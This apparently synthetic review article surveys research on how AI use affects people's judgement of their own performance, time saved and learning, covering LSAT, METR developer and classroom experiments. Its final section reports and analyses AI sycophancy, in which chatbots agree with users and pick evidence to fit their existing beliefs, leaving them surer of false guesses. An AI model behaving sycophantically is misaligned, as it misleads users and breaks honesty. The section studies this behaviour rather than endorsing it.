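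ChatGPT users scored 3.6 problems higher than people without AI and guessed their own scores to be 3.5 problems higher, so both groups overestimated themselves by almost the same amount. The published statistics imply a margin of error of about 0.8 problems on the difference in overestimation. ChatGPT could therefore have slightly increased or reduced the overestimate, but a large effect is unlikely. The two groups' bias estimates don't clearly differ either.

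(The score of 9.71 may be slightly too high. The preprint also gives separate averages for the people without AI who had taken the LSAT before, 9.50, and those who hadn't, 9.52, and no mix of these two can average 9.71. If the true figure is 9.52, people without AI overestimated themselves by 4.1 problems.)

The confidence ratings for single problems are even more favorable to ChatGPT. ChatGPT users' average confidence was about 85 and they got 67% right, a gap of 18 points. People without AI had an average confidence of about 75 and got 49% right, a gap of 27 points. This difference is weak evidence, because the slider wasn't a probability scale and the test was in effect easier with ChatGPT, but it doesn't suggest that ChatGPT made people more overconfident.

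*AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Aalto University's press release for the journal article, gives a different impression. It reports that half the participants worked without AI and that ChatGPT users overestimated their scores, but it omits that the people without AI overestimated theirs by just as much. The headline claims that AI use causes the overestimation, which the follow-up study doesn't support.

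*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) concludes that heavy or unreflective AI use weakens people's ability to monitor themselves, and reports small to moderate declines in the accuracy of their judgements. Months of heavy use could well have this effect, and the LSAT studies can't rule it out because each participant used ChatGPT for less than an hour.

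### When AI widens the gap

AI did make people more overconfident in the experiments with tempting wrong answers and with film questions. Looking separately at AI's effects on confidence and on success makes the results easier to reconcile.

| Experiment | Change in confidence with AI | Change in success with AI | Change in overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT follow-up, guessed total | +18 points | +18 points | about 0 |
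| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | +12 points | +5 points | +6 points |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, unpaid participants | +46 points | −18 points | +64 points |

(The figures are rounded, and the three experiments measured confidence in different ways.)

People's confidence rose in every case. Their success rose a lot when the AI was fairly good, rose slightly when it was right half the time, and fell when it was nearly always wrong. The gap between confidence and success therefore depended heavily on the quality of the AI, which people had little way of judging.

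The LSAT results may not carry over to current systems, because Fernandes and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. If people copied answers from a newer model that got 19 of the 20 problems right, but still guessed that they had got 17 right, they would be underestimating their score.

### A flatter pattern across skill levels

The LSAT studies provide better support for a different conclusion, that overestimation varies less between weak and strong performers when people use ChatGPT. It does still vary. In the original study, the groups were:

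| Score with ChatGPT | People | Average guess | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 or lower (average 10.82) | 110 | 15.34 | 4.5 |
| 14 | 59 | 17.39 | 3.4 |
| 15 | 55 | 17.40 | 2.4 |
| 16 | 22 | 17.68 | 1.7 |

This pattern looks like an ordinary Dunning-Kruger effect, but luck and a general tendency to guess high could both produce it. Fernandes and colleagues therefore relied on the noise parameter σ in their model, which is above 1 when people adjust their estimates too little to their own skill. In both studies, σ was close to 1 with ChatGPT and clearly above 1 without it. In the original study, it was 1.01 for the ChatGPT users (range 0.84 to 1.19) and 1.78 for the earlier sample. In the follow-up, where both groups had the same payment and rating scales, it was 1.13 with ChatGPT and 1.53 without.

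The size of the difference is easier to see in problems than in values of σ. With the follow-up's central estimates, the model predicts these average guesses:

| Expected score, out of 20 | Guess with ChatGPT | Guess without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10.7 | 11.2 |
| 10 | 14.2 | 13.8 |
| 14 | 16.9 | 16.0 |

Predicted overestimation falls from 5.2 problems for the weakest of these people to 2.0 for the strongest without AI, and from 4.7 to 2.9 with ChatGPT. The Dunning-Kruger effect is therefore better described as flatter with ChatGPT than as absent. The last row also suggests that ChatGPT users overestimate themselves by about one problem more than unaided people who do equally well. This could be the increase in overconfidence that ChatGPT users' higher scores may have hidden, but the estimates of b and σ are too imprecise to be sure of a difference this small.

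When most people copy from the same system, their scores bunch together, and a weak reasoner can do as well as a strong one. "Skill" in the model then means how well a person does with ChatGPT, not how well they reason, so the results don't show that ChatGPT gave weak performers better insight. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have made people equally skilled and equally unaware of how they were doing.

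The model also treats each problem as an independent try with the same chance of success. This is doubtful if ChatGPT kept failing on the same problems, and it is hard to tell how much σ would change as a result. Testing the same people without AI as well would help, because researchers could then sort them by how well they did on their own.

### Whether AI literacy makes people overconfident

After the LSAT problems, the ChatGPT users filled in a 31-item questionnaire about their AI literacy, meaning how well they understand AI and can assess and use it. Those who rated their technical understanding higher tended to overestimate their scores on the problems more, with a correlation of 0.21 in the original study and 0.20 in the follow-up.

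The relationship is small, with differences in self-rated technical understanding accounting for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Someone whose rating was one standard deviation above average overestimated their score by roughly 0.7 problems more than the average participant. For the other two parts of the questionnaire, critical appraisal and practical use of AI, the four correlations with overestimation ranged from 0.05 to 0.14, and only one was statistically distinguishable from zero.

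In the press release, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence", but the study doesn't show that literacy causes overconfidence. Participants rated their own knowledge of AI and weren't tested on it, so the correlation may only mean that people who rate themselves highly on one question also do so on another. They also filled in the questionnaire after the problems, and those who thought they had done well with ChatGPT may have felt more knowledgeable about AI as a result. The people who worked without AI didn't fill it in, so we don't know whether the same correlation exists among them. If it does, it has little to do with using ChatGPT.

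People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly guessed higher LSAT scores for themselves, but that self-rating had almost no relationship with their actual scores (correlations of −0.06 and −0.04). Aalto University describes the result as a reversal of the Dunning-Kruger effect, but that effect compares people by how well they perform, not by how much they say they know about AI.

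People with more technical understanding may also have been worse at telling which answers were right, but the evidence is weak. Technical understanding correlated with AUC, the measure of this ability, at −0.21 in the follow-up and −0.10 in the original study, and the original result could easily have been chance. To find out whether learning about AI changes people's self-assessment, researchers would have to teach a random half of the participants about it and then give everyone the same problems.

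### The decoupling account

Koch proposes "AI-mediated metacognitive decoupling" as an alternative to the idea that AI strengthens the Dunning-Kruger effect. The account separates four things that usually go together when people work alone: the quality of their output, their understanding, their calibration, and their opinion of their own ability. A chatbot improves the novice's essay, for example, but not necessarily the novice's understanding.

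Koch defines decoupling by three conditions, which one can compare with the LSAT follow-up.

| Koch's condition | Result with ChatGPT, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Output improves much more than understanding | Scores were 3.6 problems higher; the researchers didn't measure understanding |
| Self-assessment rises about as much as output | Guessed scores were 3.5 problems higher |
| Calibration gets worse or fails to improve | Overestimation was 3.8 problems instead of 3.9 |

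People with ChatGPT scored 3.6 problems higher than people without it, and their guesses of their own scores were 3.5 problems higher. The higher guesses were reasonable, because people were guessing their scores with ChatGPT's help. Both groups misjudged their scores by about the same amount. AI help would create a new gap between self-assessment and ability only if it raised people's opinion of what they can do by themselves, and these guesses don't measure that.

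In the original study, participants guessed before the problems that they would get an average of 11.64 right without AI. After forty minutes with ChatGPT, they guessed 11.61, so their average opinion of their unaided ability had barely changed.

The condition about calibration is also too easy to meet, because it holds whether calibration gets worse or stays the same. Koch makes a stronger claim in a diagram of the LSAT results, which shows AI improving performance but widening the gap between people's guesses and their actual scores. This matches the comparison with the older sample but conflicts with the follow-up.

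Another of Koch's diagrams shows AI users' self-assessments as high and almost level across skill levels. But the correlations in the follow-up imply that a ChatGPT user who scored one problem higher than another guessed about 0.44 problems higher on average, compared with 0.29 for people without AI. Self-assessment matched the score poorly in both groups, though slightly better with ChatGPT. Because ChatGPT users' guesses rose more with their scores, their overestimation varied less across skill levels.

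Koch's distinctions still help show what the LSAT studies left out. A person can judge a joint score realistically but badly misjudge their own understanding, which only a test without AI can reveal. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), learners tend to overestimate their understanding when they practise with support they won't have in the test, partly because help from a language model may make them feel more fluent than they are. Koch expects decoupling to be weaker when people have good independent evidence of their competence, such as expertise in the subject or feedback from someone else.

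### Taking credit for what a tool supplied

If people do overrate their own ability after using AI, one possible reason is source confusion, in which they credit themselves with something a tool supplied. Memories don't reliably record their source, so, according to the standard theory, people infer where an idea came from using clues such as how much effort it took or what else was happening at the time. When those clues are weak, they rely on how familiar the idea feels or how easily it comes to mind. A well-written suggestion that someone has read, edited and pasted into their own document could easily feel like their own.

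Psychologists studied a related mistake with search engines before chatbots became common. In nine experiments published in 2015, Matthew Fisher and two colleagues asked people questions such as how a zipper works. Half looked up the answers online, and the other half received the same answers directly. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics without outside help. Those who had searched gave themselves higher ratings, even in versions where their searches found nothing useful.

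These people seem to have mistaken having access to information for knowing it. They can't have been confused about where a particular fact came from, because the later topics were unrelated to what they had looked up. *Too humble for words* cites similar findings. People rate their ability to answer factual questions without the internet more highly when the internet is available. They also think they can explain a natural phenomenon better if they hear that experts understand it.

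An experiment by Adrian Ward tested source confusion more directly. According to PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory*, participants first answered 50 questions using Google or Wikipedia. Later they saw those questions mixed with 20 new ones and said whether they had answered each from their own knowledge or from the internet. The Google users made more mistakes than the Wikipedia users, and more often said an answer came from their own memory when they had found it online. Ward argues that Google delivers answers so smoothly that people barely notice they are looking something up.

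Later studies of the search effect have had mixed results. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) found it again in four experiments. *Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments* (Bittner and Storm, 2021) found no conclusive evidence that searching changed people's opinion of their own knowledge. The effect is probably real in some settings, but we can't safely assume it occurs with every tool.

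*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that such illusions will grow as AI makes information easier to get. They could also shrink, because a chatbot replies in its own words in a separate window and the user has to ask it for help, so its contribution may be harder to overlook than a search engine's.

The clearest test with a chatbot so far is about memory. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people thought of five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the ocean, and then wrote a sentence about each idea. They used a chatbot for some of the ideas and some of the sentences. A week later, they saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen, and said whether each idea and each sentence had come from them alone or from work with the AI.

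People were best at identifying the source of an idea when they had both thought of it and written the sentence themselves. The odds of identifying it correctly were 95% lower if the chatbot had helped with the idea and the person had written the sentence alone, and 86% lower if the person had thought of the idea and the chatbot had helped with the sentence. The drop in accuracy is smaller than the drop in odds. For example, someone who is right about 95% of the ideas they handled alone (odds of 19 to 1) would be right about half the time in the first case (odds of about 1 to 1) and about 73% of the time in the second.

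When the chatbot had helped with both steps, people did better than these losses would suggest, though still worse than when they had worked alone. Mixed work seems to be the hardest to remember correctly, perhaps because people remember making an effort but not which part it went into. Participants also overestimated how many sources they had identified correctly, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

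These odds don't measure how often people took credit for the AI's work, since people can also make the opposite mistake and attribute their own ideas to the AI. Either mistake could distort their confidence. Zindulka and colleagues point out that people who misremember AI text as their own may trust a document too much, or may blame themselves and underestimate their own expertise if they later find an error in that text.

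Other studies suggest that people give the AI much of the credit it deserves. Reading the AI's advice raised the event planners' confidence in the AI too, which *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* takes as a sign that they didn't give themselves all the credit. In experiments described in PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, people who read AI summaries before writing advice reported learning less than people who searched the web, and felt that the advice was less their own. If they had simply mistaken the AI's knowledge for their own, they should have reported learning at least as much.

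*Delegating Before Learning* (2026), a paper on students who use AI to write professional messages, offers an explanation. People gain confidence in their own ability mainly by succeeding at something themselves. A student whose AI-written email gets a warm reply learns that the AI writes good emails, and so gains confidence in the AI rather than in their own writing. This would also explain why the LSAT participants didn't change their opinion of their unaided ability, while their opinion of ChatGPT's ability, which was already too high, rose from 16.54 to 17.74.

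People who mistake a tool's knowledge for their own come to little harm if they will always have the tool. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* makes this point about doctors: a self-assessment done with a reference source open can still predict how well they will do at work if they use the same source there. A doctor who overrates her memory because she had the source open will run into trouble mainly when it is unavailable, or when it is wrong and she has to notice.

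## Misjudging time saved, effort and learning

People often decide whether to use an AI by guessing how much time or effort it will save. If they guess too high, they may never find out. Someone who thinks a chatbot saves her two minutes on every short email will write all her emails with it, so she never sees how quickly she could write one alone and keeps relying on the same guess. Likewise, a student who wrongly believes that a chatbot taught him algebra has no reason to study differently.

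### Small tasks with a chatbot

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, compared expected savings with measured ones in three preregistered experiments with 2,691 participants. The experiments used 24 tasks that people could finish alone in under five minutes. Half were easy, such as adding 27 and 56 or finding another word for "enjoy". The other half were harder versions, such as adding seven numbers or finding five synonyms. The AI was GPT-4o, in a chat box below the answer space.

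In the first experiment, 498 people chose whether to use the chatbot, and they used it on 47% of the tasks. When the researchers asked a separate sample how they would prefer to do the same tasks, people chose AI only 33% of the time. The gap was larger on easy tasks, where people used the chatbot 38% of the time but the separate sample preferred it only 20% of the time. More than half of the people who had to find another word for "enjoy" consulted the AI, although almost nobody in the other sample had wanted it for that.

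Yu and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much they use AI. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because participants stated a preference rather than a prediction, and a chat box right below the answer is tempting to use. The study also counted anyone who sent a single message as using AI, even if they were just curious or checking an answer they already had.

The second experiment measured the actual savings. One sample of 600 people predicted how much time and effort the tasks would take. Another 1,001 people did the tasks, randomly assigned to work alone or with the chatbot.

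| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| **Time saved** | **55.7 seconds** | **7.5 seconds** |
| Effort alone, from 1 to 7 | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI, from 1 to 7 | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| **Effort saved** | **0.90** | **0.62** |

The measured saving of 7.5 seconds is small enough that it could be due to chance. On the easy tasks, people with AI were on average about 10 seconds slower than people without it. The effect also varied widely between tasks. People with AI were about 89 seconds faster on a five-sentence product review, but about 35 seconds slower when they had to name the colour that black and white make.

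People spent an average of 49 seconds just writing their prompts, which is longer than people in the other sample had predicted for the whole task. Those making the predictions may have imagined the answer appearing and forgotten that they would have to ask for it and read it. They were much less optimistic about human help, expecting to save only about 11 seconds with help from another participant whom the researchers described as highly intelligent.

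The time comparison leaves out one small benefit of the AI, because the researchers first removed wrong and careless answers. These made up 4.7% of the answers from people working alone and 2.3% of those from people with AI.

### Errors about time and errors about effort

People overestimated the time AI would save them by about 48 seconds. About 43 of those seconds came from underestimating how long the task would take with AI, and only 5 from overestimating how long it would take alone. But people predicted the effort of working with AI almost exactly, and overestimated the effort of working alone.

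These errors need different corrections. Anyone can discover the first by timing a task they do with AI from the moment they start writing the prompt. They can discover the second only by doing the task alone, which someone who always uses AI doesn't do.

AI saved people about two thirds as much effort as they expected, so using it for a small task can be sensible even if it saves no time. Yu and colleagues describe much of this use as inefficient, partly because people who used AI in the first experiment reported slightly more effort than those who didn't (2.11 compared with 1.99). But the AI users had chosen to use it, perhaps because they found the task hard. The second experiment assigned people at random, so its result on effort is more trustworthy.

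### How using AI leads to more use

In the third experiment, 592 people began by doing two tasks with AI, doing two tasks alone, or filling in a personality questionnaire. They then did two easy tasks with the option of using AI. Those who had started with AI used it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. The questionnaire group used it about as often as those who had started alone, so the difference arose because using AI made people more likely to use it again, not because working alone made them less likely to use it.

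At the end, everyone rated how much they agreed that the tasks were faster to do alone. People generally agreed, but those who had done the first two tasks with AI agreed less, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Experience with the AI had made them slightly less realistic about its speed. They had not seen a clock or done those tasks alone for comparison.

Yu and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which overrating AI leads people to use it, which in turn leads them to overrate it. The experiment supports only part of this. The researchers asked people about speed after they had made their second choice, so people may have given their ratings partly to justify that choice. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that people could also have stuck with AI out of habit, without changing their beliefs. The second choice came straight after the first tasks, so it is unclear how long the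 effect lasts.

### Experienced programmers

The best-known evidence about longer tasks is a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on large public software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks from their projects and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

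| | Effect of AI on task time |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Economics experts' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
| Measured | 19% longer |

The margin of error on the measured effect is wide, but the whole range, from 2% to 39% longer, contradicts the developers' forecasts that AI would save time. Their forecasts correlated with the real times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. They had a good idea of which tasks would be long, but they misjudged how AI would change the time those tasks took.

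The measured times came from the developers' own reports on each task, which contradicted their overall impression. Someone who knows that a task took 119 minutes, and thinks that AI cut the time by 20%, must believe it would have taken about 149 minutes without AI. Going by the trial's results, it would have taken about 100. If the developers remembered their reports, they misjudged how long the tasks would have taken without AI, whereas the people with small tasks misjudged how long the AI would take. But the developers may just as easily have forgotten their reports and relied on how the work had felt.

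Developers may have thought they were working faster with AI because the work felt easier, though the trial didn't test this. Some said that working with AI took less effort. Screen recordings show that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible.

The slowdown has probably ended. In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers (range: 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the new ones (15% shorter to 9% longer). Both ranges include no effect, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the trial was missing many of the people and tasks that AI helps most.

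More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers too. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. For example, if AI halves the time for 40 of a developer's 100 one-hour tasks and makes no difference to the rest, the true saving is 20%. If she holds back half of the 40, the trial will measure a saving of only 12.5%.

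Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran AI agents in the background while they did something else, and then found it hard to say how long the agents' task had taken.

The original trial may have had some of the same bias. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls not submitting tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI. This could have made AI look less useful than it was in the developers' work as a whole. But it can't explain why their forecasts were wrong, because those forecasts were for the tasks they did submit.

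The gap between how fast developers felt they worked and their measured speed is therefore the more lasting result, although the second trial doesn't show how large that gap is with newer tools. A returning developer who still guessed that AI saved 20% of their time would now be almost exactly right, even though their ability to judge the time saved hadn't improved.

### Asking people how much they save

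Surveys are much cheaper than trials and don't require anyone to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

Even when people report accurately, how much AI speeds up a task can differ from how much value it adds. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour, when it would have taken her ten without AI. She worked ten times as fast, but if she would never have built it without AI, she hasn't saved nine hours. Her gain is whatever the dashboard is worth to her, minus the hour she spent on it.

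There are also reasons to doubt the answers. Looking back, the median respondent thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, while METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The trial involved different people and measured time, not value, so this isn't a direct contradiction. METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. Seven respondents claimed at least tenfold gains on two of the questions about value. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

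METR also checked people's answers for consistency, and removed only 3% of respondents for poor-quality answers. This is mildly reassuring, but someone who wrongly thinks AI doubled the value of their work can still answer consistently.

Any estimate of the time AI saved compares the work someone did with work they didn't do. To measure the second part, someone has to do similar tasks without AI and time them. A fair comparison requires choosing the tasks first, then randomly selecting which ones people do with AI. The time with AI should include writing prompts and checking and repairing the output, and the finished work should be as good as the work done without it.

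It takes many tasks to measure how AI affects a person's speed, which may be why people don't learn this from experience. Suppose similar tasks vary in length by about 30%. After ten tasks with AI and ten without, a developer's estimate of the AI's effect would have a margin of error of about 26 percentage points, too wide to detect a 19% slowdown. With forty of each, the margin would be about 13 points. Few people keep such records, and most don't choose at random when to use AI.

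### Practising with AI and taking the test without it

A timed comparison should include the AI if the person will always have it. A test of learning has to be done without the AI, because otherwise the score mixes what the student knows with what the AI supplied.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised on problems, and then they took an exam on very similar problems without any help. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, others had a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and others had a tutor version that was supplied with the correct solutions and gave hints instead of answers.

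| Average share of marks | Books and notes | Plain chatbot | Tutor version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 28.4% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
| Exam without help | 32.1% | 26.7% | 31.7% |

In the exam, students who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used books, while those who had used the tutor version did about as well as the book group. The practice scores alone had made both chatbots look very successful. Many students had asked the plain chatbot for the answer, which it got right only about half the time.

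An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, also reports how much students thought they had learned and how well they thought they had done after each exam. Students who had used the plain chatbot gave about the same ratings as students who had used books, although they had done worse. The ratings are too imprecise to rule out a small drop in how well the chatbot students thought they had done. The evidence is clearer for students who had used the tutor version, who thought they had done better in the exam than the students with books but had not.

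Other studies have found that good AI-assisted work can hide a lack of learning. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), students learning to write proofs got higher homework scores if they had early access to AI, but had no detectable advantage in an exam without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers who used AI while learning a new programming library weren't significantly faster than those without it, and scored 17% lower on a later quiz.

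But AI doesn't always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen half could use AI. On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, that half scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead.

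How students used the AI seems to matter a great deal. Most who used it asked it to explain things, but 9% had it do the work for them. Graders rated this group's essays 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI. When everyone wrote another essay a week later without AI, the advantage was gone. Students chose how to use the AI, so those who delegated may have differed from the others to begin with.

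### What students think they have learned

In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) randomly assigned 85 participants, mostly students, to a standard chatbot or to one of three more demanding versions, which made them explain the material in their own words, confronted them with counterarguments, or gave them hints. Participants rated their own understanding and then answered an open question, which a researcher graded. Those with the standard chatbot rated their understanding highly but had learned the least. The ratings of those who had to explain the material came closest to their actual understanding. Every group had AI, so the experiment can't show whether people would have judged their understanding more accurately without it.

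However, more AI use doesn't always go with more confidence. *Characterization and Effects of CS2 Learning with GenAI, Visualization, and Human Support* (2026) compared three kinds of help for programming students. Quiz scores were lowest with generative AI, at 4.4 out of 10, compared with 5.4 and 5.6 for the other two. Students who spent longer with the AI tended to end up slightly less confident in their own ability. Perhaps struggling students kept asking for help and noticed that they were struggling.

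After the second test, Contractor and Reyes had students estimate how many questions they had got right and how many they would have got right in the other group. Students who hadn't been allowed AI thought it would have raised their score by 25.5 points, over six times the measured effect of 3.9. Some of them may have imagined having AI during the test itself, which would make their estimate much more reasonable. Students who had been allowed AI estimated that it raised their score by 3.0 points, very close to the measured effect.

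These students may have been close to the truth about themselves mainly because they gave the AI little credit for what they had learned, rather than because using it had taught them what it was worth. They thought that AI had raised other people's scores by 11.2 points, nearly three times the measured effect, and many said that it had made no difference to their own. Experience with AI did not improve realism in Yu and colleagues' third experiment either, where people became less realistic after using it.

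## How an agreeable AI makes people more certain

In the experiments with film questions, people took on false beliefs from an AI. A chatbot can also make people surer of a false belief they already hold by agreeing with them. Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. It probably arises partly because developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them.

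*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes how an agreeable AI could mislead even a user who reasons perfectly and doesn't care about compliments. The AI picks evidence that fits what the user already thinks, and the user treats it as a fair sample of all the evidence.

### Evidence picked to fit the user's guess

Suppose Farah is trying to work out a secret rule for sets of three numbers. She has seen 2-4-6 and thinks the rule is "even numbers going up by two". The true rule allows any three even numbers. She tells a chatbot her guess and asks for another example, and it gives her 8-10-12. This fits the true rule, but the chatbot gave it to her because it also fits her guess.

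Suppose also that Farah's narrow rule allows 10 triples and the true rule allows 1,000. (These figures are roughly right for even numbers up to 20, which form 1,000 triples, 8 of which go up by two.) A random example would be 8-10-12 one time in 10 under her rule and one time in 1,000 under the true rule. So if Farah thinks the chatbot picked its example at random, 8-10-12 favours her rule by 100 to 1. A second triple like it makes this 10,000 to 1, and a third makes it a million to 1. Even if she gave her rule only a 1% chance at the start, three such triples would leave her about 99.99% sure of it.

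Her reasoning would be sound if the chatbot had picked examples at random. In that case, though, 99% of them would have broken her rule, and the first one would almost certainly have shown her that it was wrong. If she had known that the chatbot always picks examples to suit her, she would have learned nothing from 8-10-12, because she would have seen a triple like it whichever rule was true.

People can mislead themselves in a similar way with a search engine. Someone worried about coffee may search for "caffeine health risks" and find mostly risks. But a search engine can only return existing pages, while a chatbot can write something new to fit whatever the user has in mind.

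### Why users grow surer but no wiser

Batista and Griffiths show that the problem is not specific to number puzzles. Write p(h) for how strongly a user believes hypothesis h at the start, and p(d | h) for the chance of seeing example d if h is true. Bayes' rule gives the user's belief after seeing d:

new belief in h = p(d | h) p(h) / [sum of p(d | h′) p(h′) over every hypothesis h′]

The sum in the denominator is how likely the user thought it was, overall, that d would turn up.

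If the examples are fair and the user considers the true hypothesis possible, their belief in it approaches 100% as they see more examples. Each example raises their belief in the hypotheses that made it likely and lowers their belief in the others. Over many examples, belief concentrates on the hypothesis that best predicts them, and the user's initial beliefs stop mattering.

With an agreeable chatbot, the user names a hypothesis h*, and the chatbot draws its example from p(d | h*) instead of from the truth. Batista and Griffiths assume that people name each hypothesis as often as they believe it, so that someone who is 70% sure of a rule has a 70% chance of naming it. The derivation then has three steps:

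1. Among many users with the same beliefs, the share who see example d is the sum of p(d | h*) p(h*) over every hypothesis they might name.
2. This is the same sum as the denominator of Bayes' rule. When we average the new belief in h over everything users might see, the two sums cancel, which leaves p(d | h) p(h), added up over all possible examples d.
3. The chances of all possible examples add up to 1, so the result is p(h), the belief that users started with.

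The average belief therefore stays the same however long the conversations last, even though each user's belief changes. Suppose 100 people have seen 2-4-6, and each is 70% sure of the narrow rule and 30% sure of the broad one. About 70 of them name the narrow rule, see a triple that fits it, and become 99.6% sure of it. The other 30 name the broad rule, and nearly all of them see a triple that doesn't fit the narrow one and become certain of the broad one. The average belief in the narrow rule is still 70%, but nearly everyone is now almost certain, and about 70 of them are wrong. With fair examples, about 99 of the 100 would have learned the truth from the first triple.

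### The number puzzle with real people

Batista and Griffiths then gave 557 people this puzzle, with GPT-5.1 as the chatbot and "all three numbers must be even" as the rule. Everyone saw 2-4-6 first, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. They guessed and rated again after each of two more triples, whose source depended on their group.

| Source of the two new triples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
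|---|---|---|
| A list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| AI with instructions to contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| AI with instructions to confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

(A fifth group had a chatbot with instructions to validate their thinking enthusiastically, and 11.8% of them found the rule.)

The default chatbot had no instructions to agree with people, but its users ended up much like those whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses. Batista and Griffiths infer that the two chatbots behave similarly.

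However, the default chatbot's users became only slightly surer. Most of the 62-point difference between them and the people who saw random triples arose because the second group lost confidence, which was realistic, since about 70% of them still hadn't found the rule. The default chatbot mainly left people's confidence in wrong guesses intact, when better examples would have lowered it. For an ideal reasoner in Farah's position, two confirming triples would be 10,000-to-1 evidence, so people seem to have updated much less than the theory predicts. They may have suspected that the triples weren't a fair sample, or they may already have been fairly confident after 2-4-6.

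Showing people number triples that contradicted their guesses helped less than showing them random triples. This may be because a triple such as 2-8-14 does not fit "going up by two" but still fits "even numbers in rising order", whereas many random triples would fit neither.

The researchers hadn't committed to comparing the default chatbot with random triples before collecting the data, but the differences are large enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance. The comparisons they had planned showed large, clear differences in confidence but only weak differences in finding the rule. There was borderline evidence that people with the default chatbot found the rule less often than people whose AI contradicted them, and the difference between the confirming and contradicting AIs could easily have been due to chance.

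More people also dropped out of the group with random triples, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the group whose AI confirmed their guesses. But even if the missing people's confidence hadn't changed, the random group's average would still have fallen by about 48 points.

It is less clear how well the puzzle represents ordinary conversations. It took people about five minutes, nothing depended on the answer, and most of them probably had no strong feelings about the subject, which was even numbers.

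### Political opinions and personal quarrels

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics, including gun control. Some participants had a short conversation with a chatbot that affirmed their view, and others with one that challenged it. The agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, and the disagreeable ones had the opposite effect.

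The third experiment is the most relevant to the idea of biased sampling. As Hedrih (2026) explains in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, some of the agreeable chatbots gave people facts about the topic, while others only offered validation. The one-sided facts were mainly responsible for making people more extreme and more certain, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. One would expect this if people were drawing reasonable conclusions from a slanted selection of evidence.

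Greater certainty about gun control isn't necessarily overconfidence, because most political opinions can't be checked against a correct answer. But the agreeable chatbots also led people to rate themselves higher relative to the average person on traits such as intelligence and empathy. A chat about gun control gives people very little new evidence about their empathy, so these higher ratings look like overplacement.

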